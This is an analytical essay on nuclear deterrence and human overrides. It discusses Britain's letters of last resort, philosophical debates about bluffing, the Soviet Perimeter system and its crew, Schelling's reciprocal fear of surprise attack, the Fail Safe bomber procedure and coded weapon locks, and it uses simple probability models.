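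Houghton was right about the effect on $v$, whatever one thinks of the constitutional point. But even a public refusal might not eliminate deterrence, because an enemy might wonder whether Corbyn would change his mind after seeing London destroyed, or whether an officer would disobey him. Suppose the enemy put the chance of retaliation at 10% if the submarine survived, and at 9% overall. His expected loss from full retaliation would then be 90, enough to deter an attack that would gain him 10 but not one that would gain him 300. Corbyn never became prime minister, so we don't know how Russia would have judged him.

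Theresa May took the opposite approach. In July 2016, days after she became prime minister, a member of Parliament asked whether she was personally prepared to authorize a nuclear strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people. She said yes and explained that enemies had to know Britain was prepared to use its weapons.

Her answer was probably the best one for deterrence, but it was less informative than Corbyn's. A prime minister who would never retaliate has an even stronger reason to say yes than one who would, as Healey's behaviour shows. Suppose an enemy thinks a new prime minister is equally likely to be willing or unwilling to retaliate. If all the willing ones say yes, and nine out of ten unwilling ones do too, hearing "yes" should raise the enemy's estimate that the prime minister is willing from 50% to only about 53%. Hearing "no" should lower it almost to zero, because only unwilling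 leaders have reason to say it.

The letters could also become less ambiguous if prime ministers make a habit of saying whether they would retaliate. If nearly all of them say yes, one who declines to answer will look unwilling, so silence protects an unwilling prime minister only while willing ones stay silent too. For example, if 10% of willing leaders and 40% of unwilling leaders refuse to answer, an enemy who began with even odds should conclude from a refusal that there is an 80% chance the leader would not retaliate.

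### Whether a leader can sincerely threaten to retaliate

A leader who secretly intends not to retaliate is bluffing. Philosophers have argued about whether a leader could sincerely intend to retaliate, whether retaliating would be rational, and whether a whole government could bluff.

Gregory Kavka, in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), imagined a defender who can prevent a terrible attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate against innocent people. He assumed that a bluff would probably fail and that, once the attack had happened, the defender would have overwhelming moral reasons not to retaliate. He argued that the defender could then be right to intend something that would be wrong to do, because the intention would probably prevent the attack and so never be carried out.

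A rational and morally good person can't just decide to intend to retaliate, because he knows he would have no good reason to do it when the time came. Kavka concluded that it might be right for such a person to try to corrupt himself, by becoming someone who would retaliate. A government might achieve something similar by choosing vengeful officers.

Kavka later isolated the difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you ill for a day. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You will have the money before it is time to drink, so you will then have no reason to drink. Since you know this tonight, it is hard to see how you could intend to drink the toxin.

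In *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984), David Gauthier argued that it could be rational to carry out a threat that has failed to deter, because we should judge the policy of threatening and retaliating as a whole rather than judge the retaliation separately. Suppose the defender loses 1,000 if he leaves an attack unanswered and 1,100 if he retaliates, because the enemy strikes again. The chance of an attack is 1% if he sincerely intends to retaliate and 10% if he doesn't.

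| | Chance of attack | Loss if attacked | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincerely intends to retaliate | 1% | 1,100 | 11 |
| Does not intend to retaliate | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |

Before an attack, the defender is clearly better off sincerely intending to retaliate. Gauthier concluded that if it is rational to form this intention, it is also rational to act on it if deterrence fails. The obvious objection is that by then the defender has lost whatever the policy could have gained him, and he would lose another 100 by retaliating. Gauthier later agreed that a defender should not carry out this kind of threat. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that someone has reason to stick to a plan only if doing so leaves him better off than if he had never adopted it. A failed deterrent threat doesn't meet this condition.

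Even Gauthier's original argument is hard to apply to the British letters. His defender gains from being sincere because it makes an attack less likely, but an enemy can't read the prime minister's letter. If the chance of an attack is 1% whatever the letter says, the expected loss is 11 with an order to retaliate and 10 with an order not to. A prime minister who considered only these losses should order the captain not to retaliate.

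Ordering retaliation can become the better choice if the enemy can partly tell what sort of person the prime minister is. The resolve behind the order would have to reduce the chance of an attack by about a tenth, from 1% to just under 0.91%. Enemies might learn enough about that resolve from the prime minister's career and speeches. But they can also work through the backward induction themselves, and may suspect that even a prime minister who sounds fierce has ordered the captain not to retaliate.

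In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued that a state could not escape the moral problem by bluffing, because deterrence is something a whole society does together. Planners choose targets, officers train to destroy them, and voters support the policy, all on the understanding that the threat is real. A president who had privately decided never to give the order would not turn this into a bluff, because everyone else would still be committed to it. He would also be asking them to be willing to kill innocent people. The three thought that willingness was itself wrong, so they concluded that Western governments should give up their nuclear deterrents even if the Soviet Union kept its own.

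Michael Quinlan agreed with Finnis, Boyle and Grisez that bluffing was not a workable policy but rejected their conclusion. He was a Catholic, as they were, and a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, where he helped shape British nuclear policy. He argued in *Thinking About Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that weapons deter only because somebody might use them. A credible force needs real plans and trained people, and a democratic government could not depend on deceiving so many of them for decades. He thought some limited uses of nuclear weapons could be morally defended, so a government did not need to bluff.

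The disagreement about whether bluffing is possible depends partly on who would be bluffing. Finnis, Boyle, Grisez and Quinlan argue convincingly that a whole state can't bluff, because thousands of people could not all pretend to be preparing for retaliation without someone revealing the pretence. But one leader can bluff, because nearly everybody below him is sincere. Healey says he did so for years, apparently without anyone noticing.

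Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, disclosed a similar secret in *The Military Role of Nuclear Weapons* (1983). He had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, and he believed they had accepted his advice. At the time, NATO was publicly threatening to use nuclear weapons first if it was losing a war against Soviet conventional forces in Europe.

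The secret lasted about twenty years, as one might expect if only two or three people knew it. But it concerned first use, so it isn't evidence that either president would have left a nuclear attack unanswered. We also have only McNamara's word for it, since both presidents were dead when he disclosed it. Even if they accepted his advice in a quiet conversation, they might not have followed it while an army was collapsing. At most, the secret suggests that the threat to defend Europe with nuclear weapons was less likely to be carried out than it seemed, and that it may have worked anyway.

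### The cost to allies and officers

A government that hides an override from its enemies usually has to hide it from its allies too, and they may be relying on the same threat. Antena 3's *Trei dintre cele patru submarine britanice care asigură descurajarea nucleară se află* quotes a Ministry of Defence spokesperson as saying that Britain is the only European member of NATO to have committed its nuclear deterrent to defending the alliance. If a prime minister has secretly ruled out retaliation, the other members have less protection than they think. Some might have spent more on their own forces, or even built nuclear weapons, if they had known.

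McNamara's disclosure shows how such a secret can damage allies' trust long after the event. European governments had accepted American missiles, and the risk of becoming targets, partly in exchange for a promise that two presidents may not have meant to keep. They could reasonably wonder whether the president in office in 1983 meant to keep it either. Similarly, a British secret revealed under one prime minister could make allies doubt the next.

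Hiding a mechanical override would be especially difficult for Britain. Only British politicians and naval officers control the use of the deterrent, but it relies on American missile technology and know-how (Case, 2026, *Britain’s £50bn nuclear reckoning*). American engineers might well notice an unexplained device in the launch system. A prime minister's private decision not to launch would be much harder to detect, but the bluff would be expensive to keep up. Britain expects to spend 20% to 25% of its defence budget on nuclear forces over the coming years, and cutting that spending would give the bluff away.

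Secrecy harms officers in a different way. If the government keeps an override secret from the crews, they train for years to kill millions of people without knowing that someone else may stop the missiles. For officers who would be relieved to know this, the secrecy is a moral burden they can see no reason for. The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND 2008) objected to *The Human Button* partly on the ground that members of the armed forces must take personal responsibility for their actions and can't merely follow orders. Officers can't easily take responsibility for an act if their superiors have misled them about what it will do.

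The deception could also make the crews less reliable. If officers discovered that an earlier government had never intended to retaliate, they might suspect that the next order was also for show, or a test. Some would obey more readily because they expected nothing to happen, which would be dangerous in a false alarm. Others would hesitate over a genuine order.

The letters avoid part of this problem, because every captain knows that his letter may order him not to retaliate. The prime minister keeps the decision secret from the captains but doesn't lie to them about whether there is a choice.

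## Perimeter, the Soviet system that kept a human crew and was kept secret

The Soviet Union hid the existence of Perimeter, its system for retaliating after an attack had killed its leaders, whereas Britain announces that its letters exist and hides only what they say. The Soviet Union didn't tell the Americans about Perimeter, or even some of its own officials. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) quotes Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator when engineers created the system, as saying that he "was never told about Perimeter".

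Soviet leaders wanted such a system because they feared decapitation, an attack that kills a country's leaders before they can order retaliation. The journalist David Hoffman, who wrote the arms race history *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that this fear grew in the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. Soviet communications were also weak. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who headed the rocket forces' committee on science and technology, calculated that after a full-scale attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles. A rocket forces institute estimated 10%. These estimates put $r$ between 0.02 and 0.1.

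### From activation to launch

In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) reconstruct how Perimeter worked, mostly from interviews with former Soviet officers. They warn that accounts differ, but the usual version has six steps.

| Step | What happens | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | In a crisis, the Soviet command switches the system on | Leave it off |
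| Detection | Sensors register the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory | Nothing |
| Contact check | The system tests its links to the General Staff, the top military command | Order a halt, if anyone there is alive |
| Delay | The system waits for between 15 minutes and an hour | Order a halt |
| Transfer | Launch authority passes to duty officers in an underground bunker | Launch the command rockets, or not |
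| Broadcast | Command rockets fly over the country and radio launch codes to the surviving missiles | Nothing |

American intelligence saw part of this in a test on 13 November 1984, when it tracked two Soviet missiles launched forty minutes apart. The test looked unremarkable at the time. Blair (1993) explained it in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a newspaper article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles. The message enabled the station to order a launch without further instructions.

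The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. As the rocket flew, it relayed the order to an SS-18, a large intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. In a war, such rockets would have flown over the Soviet missile fields for about half an hour and signalled to the missiles directly, so the local crews could not have refused to launch.

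American officials corroborated key details of this story for Blair. The test is good evidence that a command rocket could launch a distant missile by radio, but the evidence on whether anyone had to approve the rocket's launch comes only from interviews with a small number of men.

### Conflicting testimony about the crew

Blair described a nearly automatic system. He wrote that once the General Staff had activated the radio station, "only a small team" had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that machines did everything else.

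General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, had gone further in an interview in December 1992. He said that Russia had a system called the Dead Hand, which would automatically launch every remaining missile even if an attack destroyed all the leaders and command centres, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button". *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, summarises the interview from notes rather than a recording.

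Nine months later, Hines interviewed Viktor Surikov, an engineer who said that he and his staff had designed the sensors that would trigger the command rockets. His institute's director and the party official responsible for military industry approved the design, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it. Surikov said that Akhromeev did so on the advice of Korobushin, the general who had told the Americans about the automatic system, and that the trigger "was never realized".

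Another General Staff officer, Andrian Danilevich, also said the Soviet Union had abandoned the idea. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) quotes him as saying that his colleagues thought automatic systems "too dangerous and unreliable and halted their development". But it also reports that several other interviewees said the automatic trigger was in place, for use only in a crisis.

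Hoffman's research could reconcile most of this. He concluded that the Soviet Union rejected a fully automatic system called Dead Hand and instead built Perimeter, with officers in a bunker. In ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), he calls these officers "the so-called human firewall". Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build Perimeter, gave a similar account to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for an article in *Wired*.

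The accounts with a crew are more convincing. Korobushin was talking to a researcher working for the Pentagon, and had just told him that American plans against the Soviet command would have been futile. A general who wants to be believed about that has a reason to say that retaliation is automatic. Former officers who emphasize human control may also want their country to look responsible. But Surikov had no obvious reason to say that his own invention was never built. (Much of what circulates online about the bunker comes from Thompson's article, so a reader can easily mistake one man's testimony for several independent confirmations.)

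Blair and Hoffman may also disagree less than they seem to. If a small team has to carry out mechanical procedures before the rockets can fly, the team can refuse. The two writers disagree about how much discretion the officers had.

### Whether the officers would have deliberated

Hoffman told ABC News that some experts think the well-drilled officers would have released the command rockets without hesitation, while others think they would have deliberated before starting a nuclear war. He added that the officers "had criteria", which suggests that their superiors expected them to launch once they had confirmed that certain conditions held, rather than consider whether retaliation was worthwhile.

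Thompson (2009) describes a situation that favours obedience. The officer is alone underground, surrounded by evidence that the enemy has just destroyed his homeland and everyone he knows, and he has a checklist he has trained to follow. But when Thompson asked Yarynich, who had helped to build the system, what he would do there, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." His uncertainty suggests that American planners could hardly have predicted what the officer on duty would do.

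The crew could also fail to retaliate without deciding to spare anyone. Perimeter launched only if its officers acted, so an officer who froze counts towards $v$ as much as one who refused. That probably makes $v$ higher than it would be if the launch were automatic and an equally willing officer could only cancel it.

The number of officers also affects $v$, and accounts differ on whether the bunker held one man or several. Suppose each officer had an independent 15% chance of failing to act. With one officer, $v$ would be 15%. With two officers, $v$ would be about 28% if both had to agree to launch, and about 2% if either could launch alone.

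The crew had a smaller role than Petrov in guarding against mistakes. The system would already have registered a nuclear explosion and lost contact with the General Staff before the officers received any authority. They might still have caught a fault in the sensors. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could trigger the system, Korobushin replied that it was off except during a crisis.

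That answer isn't very reassuring, since an earthquake can happen during a crisis, and a crisis can last for years. Vitalii Kataev, who worked in the Communist Party's defence department and took part in the same interview, said that his department regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and kept someone on duty every night. If the General Staff had taken the same view, it might have left Perimeter on for months.

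### A deterrent aimed at its owners

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy all life if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. A deranged American general sends his bombers to attack before the Soviets have announced it. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, tells the Soviet ambassador that the whole point of a doomsday machine is lost if you keep it a secret. He is clearly right about the film's machine, because it can't deter people who have never heard of it.

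In a passage in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), Thompson gives three reasons why the Soviet Union didn't announce Perimeter: the Soviets were very secretive, they worried the Americans would disable the system, and they had also built it "to deter themselves". One of his sources, Zheleznyakov, says in an extract in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* that the aim was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists" by assuring them that revenge would come whatever happened.

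Perimeter could restrain leaders by giving them time. After the Pershing II missiles arrived in Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners thought they would have only 10 to 15 minutes between the first radar signal and the explosions. A leader who feared that he was about to die and that nobody would then retaliate had a reason to launch on an uncertain warning. He could instead switch on Perimeter and wait, because the officers in the bunker could retaliate for him if the attack was real. If the radar had only picked up a flock of geese, there would be no explosions and the officers would not launch.

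(The geese are not just a figure of speech. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Danilevich says that false warnings from flocks of geese were one reason the Soviet Union made several people take part in the decision to launch.)

This is close to Winnefeld's idea of ordering a delayed response, except that under Perimeter the leader doesn't give the order himself. Hoffman put the leader's reasoning this way: "if I turn on the switch, I give the decision to somebody else". Blair had called Perimeter a doomsday machine in 1993. In 2009 he told ABC News that it "made everyone safer" by relieving the pressure on Soviet leaders, although he still regarded it as a symptom of a grave danger.

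We should be a little cautious about this account of the system's purpose, because it comes partly from men who worked on the system and spoke about it decades later, and they would naturally prefer to have built something that prevented mistakes. In his interview with Hines and colleagues, Korobushin presented the Dead Hand as an answer to American plans and didn't mention restraining anyone. Hoffman also traces the project to the fear of decapitation. Preventing mistakes and ensuring retaliation are compatible purposes, since a leader can wait calmly only if he expects retaliation to follow his death. But none of these accounts describes an occasion when a leader switched Perimeter on and waited.

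Even if restraint was Perimeter's main purpose, it doesn't explain the secrecy, because Soviet leaders would have been just as reassured if the Americans had known about the system. The restraint argument shows only that Perimeter was useful while it was secret. That answers Dr. Strangelove's objection that a secret doomsday machine is pointless, but it leaves fear of sabotage and ordinary Soviet habit as the reasons for hiding the system. The fear was reasonable, because the system depended on a radio bunker, which Blair placed about 40 miles south of Moscow, and the Americans could have aimed missiles at it. But the Soviet Union could have announced the system without saying where its parts were.

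Horowitz and colleagues are also puzzled by the secrecy, because a state that uses automation to limit its own choices gains only if its enemy can see that it has done so. They compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who tears out his steering wheel has to throw it out of the window, so that the other driver knows he can't swerve. Software is hard to show to an enemy like this. Perimeter was less reckless than tearing out the wheel, because leaders could leave it off and the crew could decline to launch.

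Keeping Perimeter secret may also have been dangerous. In 1980 the Carter administration adopted Presidential Directive 59, and published accounts suggested that it called for early attacks on the Soviet leadership. The Americans hoped this would deter Soviet leaders by threatening them personally. But a president in a crisis might have thought that killing them would prevent retaliation. If Perimeter worked, the Soviet Union could still have retaliated, and the president would not have known this because the system was secret.

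### What an American planner would have made of the crew

Perimeter could raise or lower the chance of retaliation. It let the Soviet Union retaliate after its leaders were dead, but if it worked as its builders hoped, it also made those leaders less likely to launch before incoming missiles landed. The invented numbers below show how these effects combine.

Suppose that without Perimeter, Soviet leaders warned of a real attack would launch 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the attack would kill them and nobody would retaliate. With Perimeter, they would launch on warning only 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, they would wait and be killed. The system would then survive to give the crew launch authority 75% of the time, and a crew with that authority would have a 30% chance of not launching.

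| | Without Perimeter | With Perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders launch on warning | 60% | 20% |
| Leaders wait, and the crew retaliates | 0% | 42% |
| Total chance of retaliation for a real attack | 60% | 62% |
| Chance of launching on an equally convincing false alarm | 60% | 20% |

In this example, Perimeter prevents two-thirds of the mistaken launches without making retaliation less likely. But if the officers had more than a one-in-three chance of not launching, retaliation would be less likely than it was before Perimeter.

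The planner's own estimate depends on how much he knows about Perimeter. The last column again puts the cost of full retaliation at 1,000.

| What the planner believes | Chance of retaliation he expects | Gain needed to make an attack worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| There is no Perimeter, and leaders would launch on warning | 60% | 600 |
| There is no Perimeter, and leaders would probably wait | 20% | 200 |
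| Perimeter exists and is fully automatic | 80% | 800 |
| Perimeter exists and has a crew | 62% | 620 |

Learning that a supposedly automatic system had a crew would lower the planner's estimate by 18 percentage points. In the notation used earlier, $r$ is 80% and $v$ is 22.5%. The overall $v$ is lower than the crew's 30% because leaders who launch on warning don't need the crew. A known human failsafe ordinarily weakens deterrence in this way, and the drop would matter only to a planner whose country stood to gain between 620 and 800.

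Deterrence is weakest when an enemy planner learns that Soviet leaders have become more patient but doesn't know that Perimeter is the reason. He expects retaliation only 20% of the time, when the real figure is 62%. So a state that uses a system like Perimeter to make its leaders more patient has a strong reason to tell its enemy about the system, including its human crew.

If Soviet leaders had behaved the same way with or without Perimeter, its crew could not have weakened deterrence. The officers received authority only when nobody above them could retaliate, so even an unreliable crew would have been better than none.

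### What Russia has said since

Blair's article made Perimeter public in 1993, but the news did not spread widely. When former CIA director James Woolsey heard about a Soviet doomsday device, he said, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that," according to an excerpt from Thompson's article on the website of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The experts who spoke to ABC News in 2009 disagreed about whether the system was still working. Hoffman saw signs that Russia had begun to shut down parts of it, Thompson thought it was on lower alert, and Blair thought it had barely changed.

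Russian commanders have since said that Perimeter is in service. General Sergei Karakaev, head of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in December 2011 that it existed and was on combat duty. He said that its rockets could deliver a launch order to missiles that Russia could not reach in any other way. His remarks confirm that the command rockets exist, but not who or what would launch them.

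Viktor Yesin, a retired chief of staff of the same forces, said in 2018 that Russia had improved the system. But Perimeter can only restore a broken chain of command and can't protect the missiles. Yesin warned that it could launch only those that had survived a first strike, and that there might not be many.

Dmitry Medvedev, a former president of Russia and now deputy chairman of its Security Council, used the system as a threat on 31 July 2025, when he told Donald Trump during an online quarrel to remember how dangerous the fabled "Dead Hand" could be. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in response. He didn't say where these were, or whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered.

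Both statements were public signals, and neither is evidence about how Perimeter works. Medvedev didn't describe any sensors, bunker or officers, and his remark doesn't show that anyone had switched the system on. Trump's announcement was hard to check, and American submarines with nuclear missiles were already on patrol within range of Russia.

Medvedev did, however, choose the name that Hoffman gives to the automatic system the Soviet Union rejected. An official who wants to frighten an enemy has no reason to mention that some officers might decide not to launch, so Medvedev's silence about the crew doesn't suggest that Russia has removed it. The older testimony doesn't show that the crew is still there, either. Even in 2009, Yarynich told Thompson the system was being continuously upgraded, and he was no longer sure whether the officers had a button, a key or some other switch.

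## When announcing a safeguard makes both sides safer

Because Perimeter was secret, American planners could not know that Soviet leaders had a reason to wait. A government that expects its enemy to launch on a false alarm has a reason to strike first, even if it has no other reason to attack. An override makes a mistaken launch less likely. Announcing it gives the enemy hope of escaping retaliation, but also removes one of the enemy's reasons to attack.

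### How fear feeds on itself

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Thomas Schelling (1958) described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may shoot because he sees that the householder thinks so. Schelling asked whether two rational players who understood this predicament could still fall victim to it. He called the compounding of their fears a "multiplier" effect.

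Suppose that each of two countries has a 2% chance of launching during a crisis for reasons unrelated to the other's fears, such as a faulty sensor. Suppose also that each percentage point of fear adds half a point to a country's own chance of striking first. Each country's fear of the other's 2% adds one point to its own chance of striking. Each then sees that the other has become more dangerous, which adds another half point, and so on until both reach 4%. If $b$ is the basic chance and $k$ is how strongly each side reacts to fear, the chance $x$ that either will launch satisfies

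$$x = b + kx, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{b}{1-k}.$$

With $b$ at 2%, $x$ is 10% when $k$ is 0.8 and 20% when $k$ is 0.9. If $k$ reaches 1, the fear never settles at a fixed level. The multiplier also magnifies reductions in $b$. When $k$ is 0.8, a safeguard that cuts $b$ from 2% to 1% on both sides cuts $x$ from 10% to 5%.

Schelling found this effect harder to produce between strictly rational players than the burglar story suggests. A government that only compares the odds will wait until its fear passes some limit and then strike for certain, so small fears don't gradually grow into larger ones. Small fears can grow if chance affects the decision, for instance because warning systems give false alarms or a cabinet is divided.

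President Eisenhower worried about something similar in early 1958, after the Soviet Union complained about an American overflight. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that his military advisers had stressed the need to retaliate if Soviet planes seemed to be moving towards the United States. He thought the Soviets might have the same attitude and mistake an overflight for the start of a nuclear war.

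### When fear makes striking first worthwhile

Consider a government that would gain nothing from attacking and cares only about how much damage it suffers. If it strikes first, it suffers retaliation with probability $r(1-v)$, so its expected loss is $r(1-v)L$. If it waits, the other side launches first with probability $x$, and its expected loss is $xL$. It does better to strike first when

$$x > r(1-v).$$

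The loss $L$ cancels out, so however terrible nuclear war would be, a government reasoning this way compares only the chance that the enemy will launch if the government waits with the chance that the enemy will retaliate if it strikes first. The values in the table are illustrative.

| The enemy's forces and override | r | v | x | Limit, r(1−v) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, no override | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Strike |
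| Vulnerable, and a known override removes most of the fear | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | Wait |
| Vulnerable, no override, less fear to begin with | 0.2 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Wait |
| Vulnerable, and a known override removes none of that fear | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.14 | Strike |
| Secure, no override | 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.90 | Wait |
| Secure, with a known override | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.63 | Wait |

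Whether the override prevents a war or causes one depends on what the government was afraid of. If 20 of the 25 percentage points in the top row are fear of a mistaken launch, an officer who stops nearly all mistakes can bring $x$ down to about 0.05. But if the 0.15 is entirely fear of a deliberate attack, he can't lower it, because he wouldn't stop an attack that his own leaders wanted, and the enemy learns only that retaliation is less likely.

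Announcing an override makes a first strike less attractive only if it lowers $x$ by more than $rv$. This threshold is 6 percentage points with vulnerable forces and 27 with secure forces. The higher threshold is harder to meet, but that hardly matters because $x$ is so far below the limit when forces are secure. An announced override is therefore most dangerous, and potentially most useful, when the announcing country's forces might not survive a first strike.

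The condition leaves out the people a first strike would kill, though when $x$ is 0.25 there is a 75% chance that waiting would bring no war. It also leaves out any gain from attacking. A gain of $G$ adds $G/L$ to the left-hand side, so a government with something to win will strike at a lower level of fear.

Making forces harder to destroy avoids the problem, whatever the enemy believes about an officer's character. In his 1960 article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling considered survival perhaps the most important quality in a deterrent force. He wanted forces that did not have to "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when the warning lights came on. Such forces would help against both false alarms and pre-emptive attacks.

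The same concern affects arms control. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling argued that, contrary to the usual view, a lower limit on missile numbers could make striking first more tempting. Suppose one side fires one missile at each of the other's and destroys 90% of them. If both sides started with 1,000 missiles, the victim has 100 left. If a treaty had limited each side to 100, the victim has ten left, which may be too few to deter the attack.

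### The bombers that turned back

The bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC) gave the Soviet Union a reason to fear an accidental war. In November 1957 their commander, General Thomas Power, said in Paris that American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs were constantly in the air. The following March, the Air Force's chief of staff told SAC to launch its alert bombers automatically in a defence emergency, under a procedure called "Fail Safe".

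Bomber crews would fly towards their targets but turn back at a set point unless they received a coded "go" order. If the radio failed, they would go home. Time's *Fail Safe* (1958) compared this to the dead man's throttle on a train, which stops the train if the driver dies and releases his grip. Crews could arm their weapons only beyond the turning point.

The Air Force's private explanation emphasized retaliation. The State Department's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* gives the Chief of Staff's reasons for the order: warning was poor, decisions were slow, and an attack might catch the bombers on the ground. Getting them into the air would protect part of the force and, he claimed, would not pose "the slightest risk" if the alarm was false. In peacetime tests, 95% of the aircraft had received the "go" word, but an actual attack would probably have damaged the radio network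 too.

The procedure mainly raises $r$. If 20% of the bombers would survive an attack on their bases, but 80% would survive by taking off and 95% of those would receive the order, $r$ rises from 0.2 to 0.76. (The survival figures are invented.) A crew that turns back for lack of orders isn't doing so out of mercy, so $v$ doesn't change. If the Soviets believed the explanation, $x$ would also fall, because a false radar signal could no longer send an American crew all the way to Moscow.

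But the bombers still had to fly out before they could turn back. On 18 April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the United Nations Security Council about nuclear-armed American aircraft flying towards its borders. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, warned that American generals might fail to recall the planes in time. According to the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *Soviet Propaganda on the Nature of the Nuclear War Threat* (1958), an American intelligence report, he later said that both countries' bombers might fly over the Arctic at once and each side might mistake the other's for a real attack.

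Under Fail Safe, the planes would turn back without being told to, which addressed Gromyko's worry about recall. His worry about the Arctic remained, because a Soviet officer watching bombers approach could not tell where they would turn back and might have had to act before they got there.

The United States responded partly by explaining the procedure again. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* reported that crews had to check a "go" order with their base and then get another confirmation. Normally only the president could give the final order, but a group of senior officials in Washington could give it if he was out of action. General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the system foolproof. The magazine said that no bomber sent up because of unidentified radar signals had ever reached its turning point, and officials denied the Soviet charges on that basis.

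A Soviet planner who believed all this should have concluded that no lone crew could start a war by mistake and that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. That is about as good a message as a deterring state can send, because it lowers $x$ without raising $v$. The article weakened the message slightly by adding that commanders could recall the aircraft at any time before they dropped their bombs. American leaders could therefore cancel retaliation they had already ordered, and the long flight gave them time to do so.

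The publicity was less deliberate than it looked. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Eisenhower and Herter*, Eisenhower was distressed that releases apparently approved by the Defense Department had led to the Soviet protest. Christian Herter, the under secretary of state, sent the White House documents showing that the whole concept had been public since November 1957. The releases described how the bombers would turn back, but they also revealed that the bombers would be flying towards the Soviet Union, and Moscow focused on the flights.

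Officials also did not rely on Moscow believing the explanation. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 367th Meeting of the National Security Council* describes a meeting in late May, after officials had renamed the procedure "Positive Control". The Joint Chiefs expected no Soviet reaction because they thought the Soviets would not recognize the flights for what they were. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, said that planners had routed the bombers to avoid setting off Soviet early warning, and that he expected the Soviets to do the same. He admitted that each side would have some intelligence about the other's flights. Allen Dulles, the director of central intelligence, nevertheless saw no need for a formal estimate of how Moscow would react.

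Eisenhower had also asked whether the bombers could circle near their turning points while leaders waited for better information. The Joint Chiefs replied that most could not, because the war plans already required nearly all their fuel. An enemy might therefore have provoked an alert and then attacked as the bombers came home with nearly empty tanks.

It is hard to tell whether the explanation reassured Soviet leaders. Their public statements suggest it didn't, but those statements were propaganda from a government that was campaigning to turn America's allies against the flights and had no reason to admit feeling safer. The Foreign Broadcast Information Service counted 119 Soviet commentaries on the flights in the 21 weeks before the protest and 249 in the next two weeks. Soviet listeners heard only three of the earlier commentaries and 15 of the later ones. The commentators also ignored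 Western assurances that the bombs aboard the planes were not fused.

### Coded locks and McNaughton's speech

Fail Safe depended on crews following the rules. Soviet broadcasts had dwelt on the possibility of a deranged pilot, who could ignore a turning point. A permissive action link, the coded lock described earlier, physically enforces the rule because a crew without the code can't arm the weapon.

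American weapons based with allied forces in Europe were the most pressing case. Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 worried that too little prevented an ally from using some of these weapons. In June 1962 President Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, which ordered coded locks for nuclear weapons assigned to NATO.

John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, discussed the locks publicly that December at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that a country could build restraint into its own military choices without waiting for a treaty. He published the speech in 1963 as *Arms Restraint in Military Decisions*.

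A Soviet reader could conclude that an allied soldier or a rogue American officer was unlikely to start a war. He could also conclude that the Soviet Union would lose nothing by installing similar locks, and by most accounts American officials hoped it would do so. Soviet locks would make an unauthorized Soviet launch less likely, which would help the United States even if Moscow doubted everything it heard about American weapons.

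Unlike an override, a lock doesn't raise $v$. In the example with vulnerable forces, a lock that lowered $x$ from 0.25 to 0.05 would leave the limit at 0.20, whereas the override lowered it to 0.14. Even if an attack stopped the code from reaching the weapon 10% of the time, the limit would be 0.18, still better than with the override.

A lock on a weapon, however, does not stop a leader who believes a false alarm from sending out the codes. To reassure an enemy worried about that, a state would need to announce better sensors, forces that can wait for explosions to confirm an attack before retaliating, or a person who can refuse to launch.

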